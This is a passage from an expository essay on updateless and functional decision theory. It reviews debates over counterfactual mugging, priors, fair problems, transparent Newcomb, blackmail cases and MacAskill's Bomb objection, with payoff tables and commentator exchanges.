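Scott Garrabrant raised a different objection in the comments, to the model's assumption that the player can randomize separately each time she reaches an information set. Game theorists more often define randomizing as choosing a complete plan at random at the start, and the two definitions can give different results when a player forgets things. Suppose two identical copies of someone must each pick A or B, and they win only if they pick differently. With separate coin tosses, they win half the time. If both follow a single randomly chosen plan, they pick the same letter and always lose. The absent-minded driver's best average likewise falls from 4/3 to 1 if he cannot randomize at each exit. Slepnev answered that it seems reasonable to let the driver toss a coin, and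 edited the post to make the assumption explicit. Garrabrant accepted this as a modelling convention but noted that a deterministic machine cannot randomize unless someone gives it a source of randomness.

Slepnev also thought the model could not capture Agent Simulates Predictor at all. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor will predict. A commenter, lackofcheese, drew a tree for it anyway, but had to include an unknown probability for what the predictor would expect of an agent that always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts. If that probability is above 1000/1001, doing the opposite becomes the best policy. Slepnev still thought that uncertainty about the results of calculations needed its own theory. Lackofcheese agreed that a diagram has an uncontroversial best strategy but does not help anyone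 tell whether it is the right diagram.

### A being that rewards refusal

The description of counterfactual mugging supplies the prior, because Omega says the coin was fair. Outside a stated problem, the agent must get its prior elsewhere. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, observes that people applying UDT to a puzzle generally assume that the agent's prior equals the probabilities in the description, and asks how the agent came to have it. An agent born with exactly that prior and put straight into the puzzle is not very realistic. A more plausible agent starts with a broad prior and learns about coins and predictors from experience, but then the rest of that prior can affect what UDT recommends.

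Caspian, a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging*, gave an early example involving No-mega, which is as honest as Omega but asks for nothing. No-mega predicts what each person would do if Omega asked for $100, and gives $10,000 to those who would refuse. If p is the prior chance of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the chance of meeting Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

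One reply in the thread was that an agent facing Omega can ignore No-mega, since the chance that Omega exists is by then close to 1. This is a good answer for an agent that judges by updated probabilities, but a UDT agent can't use it, because dismissing No-mega because it has met Omega is the same step as dismissing heads because it has seen tails. Another commenter suggested that No-mega is no likelier than a being that rewards people who would pay, so the two should cancel. They do cancel if the agent's prior gives them equal weight and their rewards are equal, but the puzzle gives no reason to assume this. Neither being appears in the puzzle, and the figure of $4,950 was calculated as if both had a probability of zero.

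Demski later developed the problem with a place he calls Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to act on updated probabilities. Suppose an agent's prior gives Lizard World and Earth a probability of one half each, and Omega will make its offer on Earth. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, a UDT agent will refuse to pay on Earth, even when it can see that it is on Earth. If the prior odds against Lizard World were a million to one, the reward would have to be worth about $5 billion for the agent to refuse. Limiting how much the agent can value any outcome would help, but a broad prior contains many strange worlds.

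A commenter objected that any Bayesian can have this problem: someone convinced that God will reward people for not eating apples will avoid apples all her life. Demski accepted the comparison but thought the problem was considerably worse for UDT, because an agent that updates can at least drop a hypothesis once the evidence rules it out, while a UDT agent keeps acting for the sake of worlds it knows it is not in. Another commenter repeated the point about cancelling. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he did not expect everything to cancel. He thought such possibilities would often influence a UDT agent with an ordinary broad prior more than what it knew about its surroundings. Neither side has shown how often this would happen, since that depends on the prior.

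### An unknown digit of pi

Omega might use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for $100 if the digit is odd and, if it is even, paying $10,000 to those who would have paid. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each possibility a probability of one half, so the expected value of a policy of paying is again $4,950. But this probability describes only the agent's ignorance, because the digit is fixed, whereas a fair coin lands heads about half the time whatever anyone believes. An agent that had already calculated the digit would have no reason to use one half.

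Lackofcheese thought that Slepnev's trees could handle this case given a prior over mathematical facts, and that any split other than 50/50 would be hard to justify. Slepnev replied that one of the two branches is logically impossible, and nobody has said what else is true in it. For example, if the digit were even, a second method of calculating it might agree with the first, or the calculator might blow up. A coin toss doesn't have this problem, because a world in which the coin landed the other way is consistent.

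Much also depends on who picked the digit. If Omega looked for an odd one before making the offer, people who pay lose $100 every time. Soto suggests that Omega guard against this by asking the agent for a random number before explaining the game, then using the digit at that position. About half the calculated digits of pi are even, so over many rounds the payers would do about as well as with a coin. This way of selecting the digit produces both outcomes, so the prior describes more than the agent's ignorance. An agent who simply hears about one particular digit has no such assurance.

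A commenter on Soto's post proposed that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on observations. Such an agent pays in the coin version and never has a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay in the pi version once it had calculated the digit itself, and the commenter accepted that loss. Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, doubted that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, and that other agents would respect the line if they could profit by crossing it. The commenter answered that the line is clear enough for a machine with a defined input channel. The proposal seems workable for such a machine, though it gives up an average of $4,950 in Soto's random-position version whenever the machine has already calculated the digit.

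### When the early prior is a bad one

A policy that maximizes prior expected value is only as good as the prior. Demski gives the example of an Omega that returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. Over fifty years the agent would pay $260,000, whereas on heads it would have received $26 million. The repetitions amount to a single bet with larger stakes, so a UDT agent never stops paying.

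Demski expected that many readers would feel foolish by the hundredth week, but several commenters did not and said they would keep paying. If the coin was fair, they have the stronger argument, because the policy is as good by the prior in week 100 as it was in week 1. The case is more troubling if the agent's early probability of one half was a mistake, because the agent will still pay every week and nothing it observes will make it stop.

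Demski used another example to argue that UDT can prevent an AI system from learning what people want. Suppose the system starts out thinking its makers are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and will later find out which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Slepnev had pointed out that UDT handles simple cases like this, since the best policy is to wait for the evidence and act on it, as the middle column below shows. The right-hand column assumes that whichever value is correct also applies to what the system would have done in the other world.

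| Policy | Values concern only the actual world | Values concern both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Whichever the evidence supports | 95 | 95 |
| Whichever the evidence opposes | 0 | 95 |

In the right-hand column the best policy is to make rainbows whatever the evidence shows. Demski calls hypotheses of this kind nosy neighbours. Slepnev doubted that they make sense. Demski answered that someone might value certain mathematical facts, and that these include facts about what a simulation of another world would contain. He also said that his argument does not depend on the hypotheses making sense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that an agent normally gets rid of by learning.

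Other agents make a poor prior more dangerous. In response to a common claim that superintelligent machines will avoid conflict because they will be updateless, Soto used the game of Chicken to show what could go wrong. Two drivers head towards each other. Suppose going straight while the other swerves is worth 10, a crash is worth −100, and anything else is worth 0. If each driver is initially 95% sure that the other will swerve for someone who has committed to going straight, committing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Both drivers commit and crash, although each chose the best policy by her own prior. A driver who waits to see what the other does can avoid the crash, but anyone who expects her to wait can commit first and make her swerve.

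Demski had earlier identified this as one of two places where UDT does not generalize. A single agent can reasonably coordinate all its possible selves around one prior, but separate agents have no common prior, and each wants to settle its policy before the others do. In a passage that Soto quotes, Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The second place is uncertainty about mathematics. Thinking longer is a way of updating, so an agent that refuses to update must choose its policy using the crude beliefs it had before it thought. Demski still considered it sensible to be updateless about ordinary facts such as coin tosses, though he was uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently.

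Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Soto that a UDT agent need not fear information. It can learn anything and still act as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning never sets it against its other possible selves. Soto agreed, but said the difficulty is deciding which acts should depend on which information. That choice depends on the prior, so agents with different priors will choose differently and may conflict. Yudkowsky's reply is right about a single agent with a good prior, but it does not explain why several agents would have compatible priors. Soto said he had seen no convincing argument that they would.

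### Proposals for revising the prior

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider agents that have failed to think of some relevant possibility. They propose that an agent who becomes aware of such a possibility work out the prior it should have had if it had been aware of it all along, and then judge its commitments by that prior. Suppose someone has resolved to pay Omega and only then hears of No-mega. Under this proposal, she asks what probability she should have given No-mega beforehand, and keeps her resolution if it is below 33%. She still ignores the facts that the coin landed tails and that Omega was the one who turned up.

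A critic commenting on *Open-minded updatelessness* argued that agents need not plan for future changes of belief, because a rational agent's expected future probabilities already equal its present ones. Macé, Clifton and Kollin replied that their agents can satisfy a version of this principle suited to growing awareness. The usual version covers only the possibilities an agent has already thought of, so it does little to help an agent that has just thought of a new one. A larger gap in the proposal is that the agent still needs a way to decide what probability it should have assigned to the new possibility.

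Demski's version also takes observations into account. Under a condition he calls Eventual Learning, an agent at time t follows UDT using the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to some earlier time f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. If the lag is a year, the agent pays the weekly Omega for about a year and then treats the coin as having landed tails. By the original prior, this policy is worth about $257,000, much less than paying forever, but it does not bind the agent permanently to a mistaken prior. Demski presents the condition to show that UDT can conflict with learning, which people assume without saying so whenever they give an agent the right prior for a puzzle. He does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

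Demski also has an imaginary critic argue that any agent that updates will wish it had been built not to, and will rewrite itself accordingly. The critic adds that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski answers that an agent can expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones without knowing what they will be, and that an agent starting from a broad and foolish prior might well rewrite itself to become less updateless. When he wrote this in 2024, he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT, meaning a theorem showing that UDT agents would choose to keep UDT.

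One commenter thought there were counterexamples. The choice a person makes in programming a machine today correlates mainly with other people's choices, but the machine's own choice a thousand years later might correlate mainly with those of other advanced machines. The person could then have reason not to let the machine act on its own correlations. Demski replied that tiling always depends on assumptions, and that this case seems to violate one that UDT needs anyway, that an agent affects the world only through its policy and not through how or when it arrives at that policy. The commenter agreed that this assumption would remove the counterexample but doubted that it holds in practice.

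*Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski and two co-authors, sketches basic tiling results for several versions of UDT. These results concern whether an agent that already has a prior would keep its decision rule, not whether the prior was good. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Cole Wyeth uses UDT as a test case to argue that consistency, as a standard for rational agents, can conflict with learning when pushed to extremes. By 2026 Demski had acknowledged that UDT has to be supplied with a prior.

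## Fair problems and situations an agent's choices rule out, 2017 to 2019

An agent in the world needs some source for its prior, but someone comparing decision theories can take one from a puzzle's description. She can imagine giving the same puzzle to many followers of each theory and see which group earns the most on average. Yudkowsky and Soares based much of their case for FDT on such comparisons.

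Comparisons of decision theories by their payoffs are easy to rig. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined a predictor who rewards people for always picking the alphabetically first option and punishes everyone else. People who followed that rule would get rich, but it would still be a bad way to make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limited their claim to problems they call fair, where the agent has accurate beliefs and "the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". They wrote that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT in these problems, and that they had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it does worse than a rival.

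By this standard, Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the predictor fills the box for anyone she expects to take only that box, whatever their reasons. It would be unfair for a predictor to leave the box empty because she scanned an agent's brain and found that it follows CDT, or to pay people a million dollars in one game because they would two-box in another.

The requirement of accurate beliefs also excludes some problems, including the usual smoking lesion case. If everyone in a population follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion among them. An EDT agent from that population who believes in the correlation is mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that EDT can "rightfully claim abuse" and recommend that philosophers drop the example.

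Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they have not fully defined fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what the player does, so the game seems to meet their definition. But an FDT agent will always match its copy and lose, while CDT and EDT agents may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares think a CDT agent should face a copy of itself instead, but do not know how to make such substitutions in a general and principled way.

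Chris Leong's LessWrong post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) suggested that the definition may also be too narrow. He imagined a reward that depends on both a program's answer and how long the program runs. If behaviour means the answer, this breaks the rule that only behaviour should matter. But a program that could quickly work out which combination gives the highest reward, and then either stop or keep running, could always get that reward. Leong would call the problem fair in a limited sense, because a well-designed agent can always win it.

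### Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is a harder test of this standard than the original, because the agent can see what is in the boxes. The predictor fills the large box only if she expects the agent to take just that box when it sees that the box is full. A policy specifies whether the agent takes one box or both when the large box is full and when it is empty, so there are four policies.

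| Policy | What the agent can see if prediction is perfect | Payoff if prediction is perfect | Average payoff if prediction is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, one if empty | Full box only | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | Full box only | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Both if full, one if empty | Empty box only | $0 | $10,010 |
| Both if full, both if empty | Empty box only | $1,000 | $11,000 |

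CDT and EDT agents who saw that both boxes were full would take both, for $1,001,000. But if the predictor is perfect, nobody ever collects that much, because an agent who would take both full boxes will never see them full.

With a 99% accurate predictor, every combination of policy and box contents is possible. Suppose 100,000 agents follow the second policy and another 100,000 follow the fourth, which is always to take both boxes. About 99,000 of the first group see a full box and leave with $1,000,000. About 1,000 of the second group also see one, and they leave with $1,001,000. Everyone else sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. Agents who follow the fourth policy get $1,000 more than the others when the box is full and the same amount when it is empty, but they average $979,010 less overall.

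### Soares on making bad outcomes inconsistent

In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares gave a reason for preferring the average over everyone. The piece, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent. The correspondent suspected that many puzzles about perfect predictors contradict themselves, in which case it would not matter what a theory recommends in them. Soares replied that whether a description is contradictory can depend on who the agent is. In his view, the purpose of a decision is to make descriptions of bad outcomes contradictory.

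Soares's simplest example has no predictor. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit its brain and make it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, after which it will need a $1,000 hospital visit. The description adds that the agent knows it will take the $100 if and only if a ray hits it. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a ray had hit it, for a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1, and the description is true of it. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 anyway, which makes the description false. Nobody can put such an agent into this problem, and Soares counts that in the agent's favour.

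He applied the same idea to a blackmail problem from his earlier work with Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it does. She sends a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases, when the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay, or when it has termites and the homeowner won't. A homeowner who would pay therefore gets the letter only when her house has no termites, and one who would refuse gets it only when it does. If the chance of termites is 10%, a refuser loses $100,000 on average. A payer loses $100,900, because she also pays $1,000 in the 90% of cases without termites. EDT recommends paying, since payment would be evidence that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT recommend refusing.

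The correspondent objected that the best plan at the start is to refuse, but that someone who already has the letter should pay, because with a perfect predictor her paying would mean that she has no termites. Soares disagreed, arguing that the predictor has to work out what the homeowner would do with a letter before sending one to a sound house. If she would refuse, sending it would create a contradiction, so the predictor will not send it. As he put it, forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked". The predictor's expectation of a refusal determines which houses get letters, even though refusing does not make a letter disappear once it has arrived.

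Ben Levinstein, who worked with Soares on a related paper, compared this with backward induction in game theory, which also starts from points that rational players would never reach. But game theorists usually draw the opposite conclusion. Under Selten's requirement, a player who reaches such a point must do what is best from there on, even if her plan should have kept her from reaching it.

The argument from contradiction works only if prediction is perfect. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a damaging secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she expects payment, so if she is never wrong, someone who would refuse never gets blackmailed. If she wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000.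 FDT therefore recommends refusing, even after the victim has received the threat and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were above 0.1%, FDT would recommend paying.

The victim can refuse and lose the million without contradiction. Her choice makes sense only if the blackmailer's error rate still matters after the error has happened. Soares described the purpose of a decision theory as making bad futures "impossible (or at least very unlikely)", but someone can accept the argument about impossible situations without accepting it about unlikely ones. The predictor in Bomb also makes errors, so a defender of taking Left must rely on the argument about unlikely situations.

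The correspondent later made a similar complaint, that FDT may be best *ex ante*, but someone who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she now knows. Soares answered that even a CDT agent should want to commit now to behaving like an FDT agent in problems that begin later. For problems that have already begun, he conceded that CDT is internally consistent and that no argument would persuade a true CDT agent.

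Soares thought an example might still persuade people. A researcher has a copy of an AI system's original code and could release a virus that would cost the researcher and the system $150 million each, unless the system pays the researcher $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay. A CDT system that has the chance to rewrite itself to refuse payment doesn't do so, because rewriting itself now cannot change the copy. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects the money. Soares offered the case to readers who have not settled on a theory and who find this result unacceptable.

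### Leong and Demski on situations an agent cannot be in

Leong's post had started from transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. Someone who sees the full box can infer that she will take only that box, since only people who do so could see it full. Leong concluded that, strictly speaking, it makes no sense to ask what she should do, because only one act is consistent with what she knows.

His remedy is to erase some of her information. If she forgets that the box is full and what she is going to do, two consistent possibilities remain. In one she sees a full box and leaves with $1,000,000, and in the other she sees an empty box and leaves with $1,000, so one-boxing is clearly better. But Leong notes that this also requires evaluating whoever is there at the end, whatever she sees, instead of only the agent who sees the million. He considers this natural, but someone who favours evaluation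 after observation would refuse to do it, so erasing the information does not settle the dispute.

In the comments on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Demski asked what Leong thought of Soares's motto. Leong more or less agreed with it, but in a sense that made it trivial, because once erasure has produced several consistent possibilities, choosing the best one is the same as avoiding the others. Without erasure, he found the motto strange. If a description completely fixes the agent and the world, only one act was ever possible, and the outcomes of the others were inconsistent from the start. He wanted to know which of those outcomes count as ones the agent could have chosen.

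Demski replied that the motto was useful against philosophers' habit of judging a theory by its advice in situations that nobody who follows the advice could be in. He thought that EDT deserves credit if its followers cannot form the population that the smoking lesion problem describes, and that CDT deserves blame in transparent Newcomb because following it makes it impossible to see the full box. He added a case in which the agent should rule out its own situation. Omega cooks dinner for a guest and serves only dishes that it predicts the guest will eat. A guest who is served a dish he hates can infer that he will eat it. He should still be someone who would refuse it, because then Omega would never serve it.

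Leong answered that such cases rate an agent on whether anyone can put it in a situation, not on what it would do there. Sometimes nobody can because the problem is badly formulated or outside the range of problems the theory covers. At other times, the fact that nobody can is a real consideration for or against the theory. He suspected that holding an agent responsible for every situation it cannot be in would hide a deeper confusion.

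This is a fair objection to using the motto as a general rule. The smoking lesion problem and transparent Newcomb both describe situations that some agents cannot be in. The description of transparent Newcomb includes a predictor who keeps two-boxers away from the full box. The description of the smoking lesion problem asserts a correlation without mentioning that a population of EDT agents could not produce it. Leong's post contains a partial test for telling good problems from bad ones: if no erasure yields consistent alternatives, there is no decision problem. Demski thought this left too much open, because there are many ways to choose what to erase.

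They also disagreed about how to describe an act in a situation that never occurs. Leong preferred to imagine a program receiving an input that represents a full box. The program can have a definite response to that input even if it never receives it, so a perfect predictor has something to predict. Demski said this was almost his own view, but that an agent can also learn what it will do from its own reasoning, which is not an input in the ordinary sense. By the end, they differed mainly over what to study first. Leong wanted a standard by which an outside observer could judge an agent, and Demski wanted to know how an agent that is part of the world should judge its own options. Later in 2019, in his reply to MacAskill, Demski instead required the problem itself to come with a way of putting agents into it.

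### Lewis on riches for the irrational

Philosophers were arguing about average payoffs long before FDT. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), took his title from the one-boxers' taunt to two-boxers like him. He answered that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". By the time the two-boxers chose, their opaque boxes were empty, so neither choice would have got them the million. Lewis called one-boxers "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that their choice caused the money to be there.

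He then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this answer. They would if a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people whatever rationality turned out to be. To test this, Lewis imagined a new predictor who announces that she will leave the million only for people she expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxing is strong evidence of the million, so EDT recommends it. If it is two-boxing, EDT recommends two-boxing for the same reason. If the choices are tied, she never leaves the million, and two-boxing wins by $1,000, so they are not tied after all. The announcement therefore contradicts itself. EDT agents cannot know in advance that the predictor will reward only the choice their theory rejects, whereas CDT agents in Newcomb's problem do know this.

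Lewis called the result a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its own view of whether the one-boxers' wealth proves anything. *Richness and rationality* later also argued that the argument from riches fails to resolve the debate about CDT. To defeat the comparison by average payoff, Lewis would have needed to justify ignoring the predictor's earlier decision without assuming CDT, and he admitted that the obvious argument for ignoring it fails.

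His proof also helps explain FDT's good record in fair problems. If a predictor announces that she will reward people for a particular choice and can foresee what they will do, FDT will normally recommend that choice. EDT no longer does so once the boxes are transparent. In *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe, a two-boxer, tells the richer Erica that comparing their winnings is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. She also reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes. EDT recommends taking both boxes in that game, so an evidentialist who uses the taunt against CDT has to explain why an FDT agent can't use it against her.

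### Wells on unequal opportunities

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells developed Chloe's complaint into a test for when average payoffs are good evidence. In a game he calls Bluecomb, an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and makes about $1,000,000 a month. Green, who doesn't, always takes both and makes about $1,000. Blue is much richer because of his eye color, but he leaves $1,000 behind every month for no reason.

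Wells argues that Newcomb's problem is similar. Suppose the predictor scans each player's brain for a property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers then get rich because people with E usually find a full box. Wells says average payoffs reflect the quality of people's decisions only if everyone has an equal opportunity to do well. In his example of equal opportunity, a fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill, and players may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain an average of $1,000, and those who pay lose an average of $2,000. Both groups are equally likely to find the check, so the difference is due to their choices.

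A more complicated version applies this test to EDT. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the player will pay for the box. She turns a light on if the box holds the check and she expects the player to take it for free, and leaves it off if it holds the bill and she expects the player to pay. Otherwise she tosses another coin to decide. Players may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid looking.

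| What a player who trusts the predictor expects | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

These are EDT's figures for a perfect predictor. They make paying look $333 better whatever the light shows, although paying cannot improve what is in the box. An EDT agent foresees that it would pay if it looked, so it spends $2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000. Both had the same chance of a check, so by Wells's standard the comparison is fair and EDT does worse.

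FDT does as well as CDT here. The contents of the box do not depend on the prediction, so the policy of taking the box for free earns $1,000 on average, and no other policy earns more. Wells's new case is therefore evidence against EDT but not against choosing by prior expected value.

Wells's objection to Newcomb's problem does apply to FDT, but it depends on the comparison between E and eye colour. If Blue decided to take both boxes next month, his eyes would still be blue and he would collect $1,001,000. Whether E would also stay the same depends on what it is. If E is a trait that merely accompanies one-boxing, as the lesion accompanies smoking, then FDT also recommends taking both boxes. But if the predictor simulates the player's reasoning and she reasons her way to two-boxing, the simulation will have done so too. Wells counts anything the player cannot causally influence as part of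 her circumstances, including the result of the simulation. To defeat the comparison by average payoff, he would need to show that this is the right way to separate circumstances from choices. An FDT supporter separates them differently and will say that every player had the same opportunity to be someone who one-boxes.

### Schwarz on what to measure

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz published his reasons for advising a philosophy journal not to accept Yudkowsky and Soares's paper in its existing form. He doubted that their definition of a fair problem was neutral. If "depends on the agent's behavior" means that the behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means something closer to control, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz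 had a vague idea of a third reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, though not all, but he thought it was tailored to FDT.

Schwarz also questioned what it means for one decision theory to do better than another. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never be in a similar position again. FDT tells her not to pay, since people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz called this insane, because she is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. Among people in her position, those who follow CDT do far better than those who follow FDT. FDT's followers do better only if the comparison also includes people who weren't blackmailed.

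Schwarz accepted that an engineer designing an agent might care about this wider comparison. But the engineer could also build a CDT agent so proud that it would rather be ruined than pay, and blackmailers would avoid it for the same reason they avoid an FDT agent. A good record against blackmailers therefore does not show that FDT is the right account of rational choice.

Another of his examples makes it unclear whom to include in the average. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. Among people who exist, those who choose not to have children are happier. FDT can look better only if the average also includes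 people who were never born.

Yudkowsky and Soares might call this case unfair because the man's existence depends on what his father did in a different dilemma. They would then have to explain why a father who computes the same decision function differs from a predictor who does.

In January 2019, a commenter replied that nearly all the situations in which Schwarz had CDT doing better were logically impossible. A perfect blackmailer would never threaten an FDT agent, and a perfect predictor would never show a CDT agent a full box. If the predictors could make mistakes, those situations would be possible but rarer than the ones in which FDT does better, so FDT would still win on average. Schwarz said he had meant fallible predictors, so his cases were possible. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents when averaged over a population, but he did not think this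 was the right test. He preferred to compare how well the theories do over a broad range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about", and admitted that he could not prove this was better.

Schwarz's test still needs a way to weight the problems in that range. In transparent Newcomb, he can treat the full box and the empty box as two separate problems, and taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each, whatever their weights. But this gives one-boxers and two-boxers the same weights, although the predictor shows them full boxes at very different rates. To rebut the comparison by average payoff, he would have to justify ignoring that difference without assuming that an agent's policy is irrelevant to what it sees.

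## MacAskill's Bomb objection and Demski's reply, 2019

Schwarz thought that someone facing blackmail should consider only the choice in front of her, but he could not prove this to a supporter of FDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (September 2019), MacAskill turned a similar thought into a general principle, which he called Guaranteed Payoffs. He holds that an agent who is certain about the state of the world and the utility of each available act should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent doesn't need to calculate expected value, because it has no probabilities to weigh.

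MacAskill used Bomb to show that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs. He stipulates that the agent sees the bomb and is certain what taking each box would do. The agent would burn to death if it took Left but only lose $100 if it took Right, so the principle requires Right. The FDT agent instead imagines its decision function returning Left everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's simulation. In that case the predictor would have foreseen Left and planted no bomb, so FDT recommends taking Left to save $100. MacAskill found this much less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

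One could object that nobody should be completely certain of what they see. MacAskill replied that an agent is certain of whatever it counts as evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty anyway. For example, if the agent values its life at $10 million and thinks there is a 1% chance that the bomb is fake, taking Left costs it $9.9 million on average. Right is better unless the agent thinks the chance that the bomb is real is below one in 100,000. Guaranteed Payoffs is therefore the limiting case of a broader view, that an agent should choose using only the probabilities it has after the observation.

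Demski saw a different difficulty with certainty: an agent certain of everything would also be certain of its own act, and would have nothing left to choose. He set this aside and suggested a version of the principle that an FDT agent could accept. It applies only when a problem contains no uncertainty even before the agent observes anything. For example, someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill, with no predictor involved, should take the $100. This version does not cover Bomb, because MacAskill needs either a predictor who sometimes fails, which brings in prior uncertainty, or a perfect one, in which case an agent who would take Left can never see the bomb.

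### What else the principle forbids

Readers of the essay replied that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids some acts that many people consider sensible. Their main example was Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once he reaches the city, he is certain to be safe whether or not he pays, and certain to be $1,000 better off if he doesn't, so paying would violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

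CDT and EDT agents would not pay either. If they know this about themselves, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves nearly all of them in the desert. Out of 100,000 people who would pay, she rescues 99,000 and wrongly leaves 1,000, for an average loss of $10,990. Out of 100,000 who would not, she rescues only 1,000, and the average loss is $990,000. The difference of $979,010 is the same as between one-boxers and two-boxers in transparent Newcomb with a 99% accurate predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two problems as equivalent because in both, an agent gets $1,000,000 only if someone expects it to give up $1,000 afterwards.

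A commenter called Vaniver, who worked at MIRI, offered a smaller example. A good predictor proposes a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against the agent's $1. If the agent wins, the predictor pays only if she thinks the agent would have paid after losing. Once the agent has lost, paying costs it $1 and brings nothing in return, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids paying. But an agent who would pay gains 50 cents a bet on average, while one who would refuse can never win anything. This is counterfactual mugging for small stakes, except that the agent agreed to the bet beforehand.

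Other commenters mentioned promises, nuclear retaliation and the right to silence. An innocent suspect does better by saying she is innocent. But if she stays silent only when she is guilty, her silence gives her away. To avoid both lying and confessing, she would have to stay silent even when she is innocent, which is certain to leave her worse off in that interrogation. In ordinary life she might do so for the sake of later interrogations. Guaranteed Payoffs rules out her silence only when it has no later benefit, and MacAskill wrote Bomb so that there is none.

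These cases show that following the principle can leave someone worse off, but they don't refute it. MacAskill mentions Parfit's hitchhiker himself, and he can agree that a man in the desert should hope to be the kind of person who pays. To refute the principle, a critic would need a clearly rational act that it forbids. Paying the driver comes closest, because many people think the man should pay. But he has given his word to someone who saved his life. If he cares about keeping it, he may prefer to pay, and then Guaranteed Payoffs allows it.

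Yudkowsky and Soares noticed this moral element too. They point out that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, and conclude that intuitions that depend on framing in this way deserve little trust. This is reasonable, but it also weakens any appeal to the hitchhiker as a counterexample.

### Demski's construction principle

Demski posted his comments on a draft of MacAskill's essay beneath the published version, along with a shorter reply. In the reply he proposed his own principle, that anyone who poses a decision problem should already know of "a well-specified way to predictably put agents into that scenario". He called this the construction and added, "We then evaluate agents on how well they deal with the construction."

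In a rough version of the construction for Bomb, someone simulates an agent and records the simulation's choice as the prediction, reversing that prediction once in a trillion trillion runs. She then puts a bomb in Left if the prediction is Right, writes the note, and brings in the real agent. Repeating this with many agents produces every outcome the description allows, each at its stated rate. Demski would judge the agents by their average result over all these runs, including those where Left is empty.

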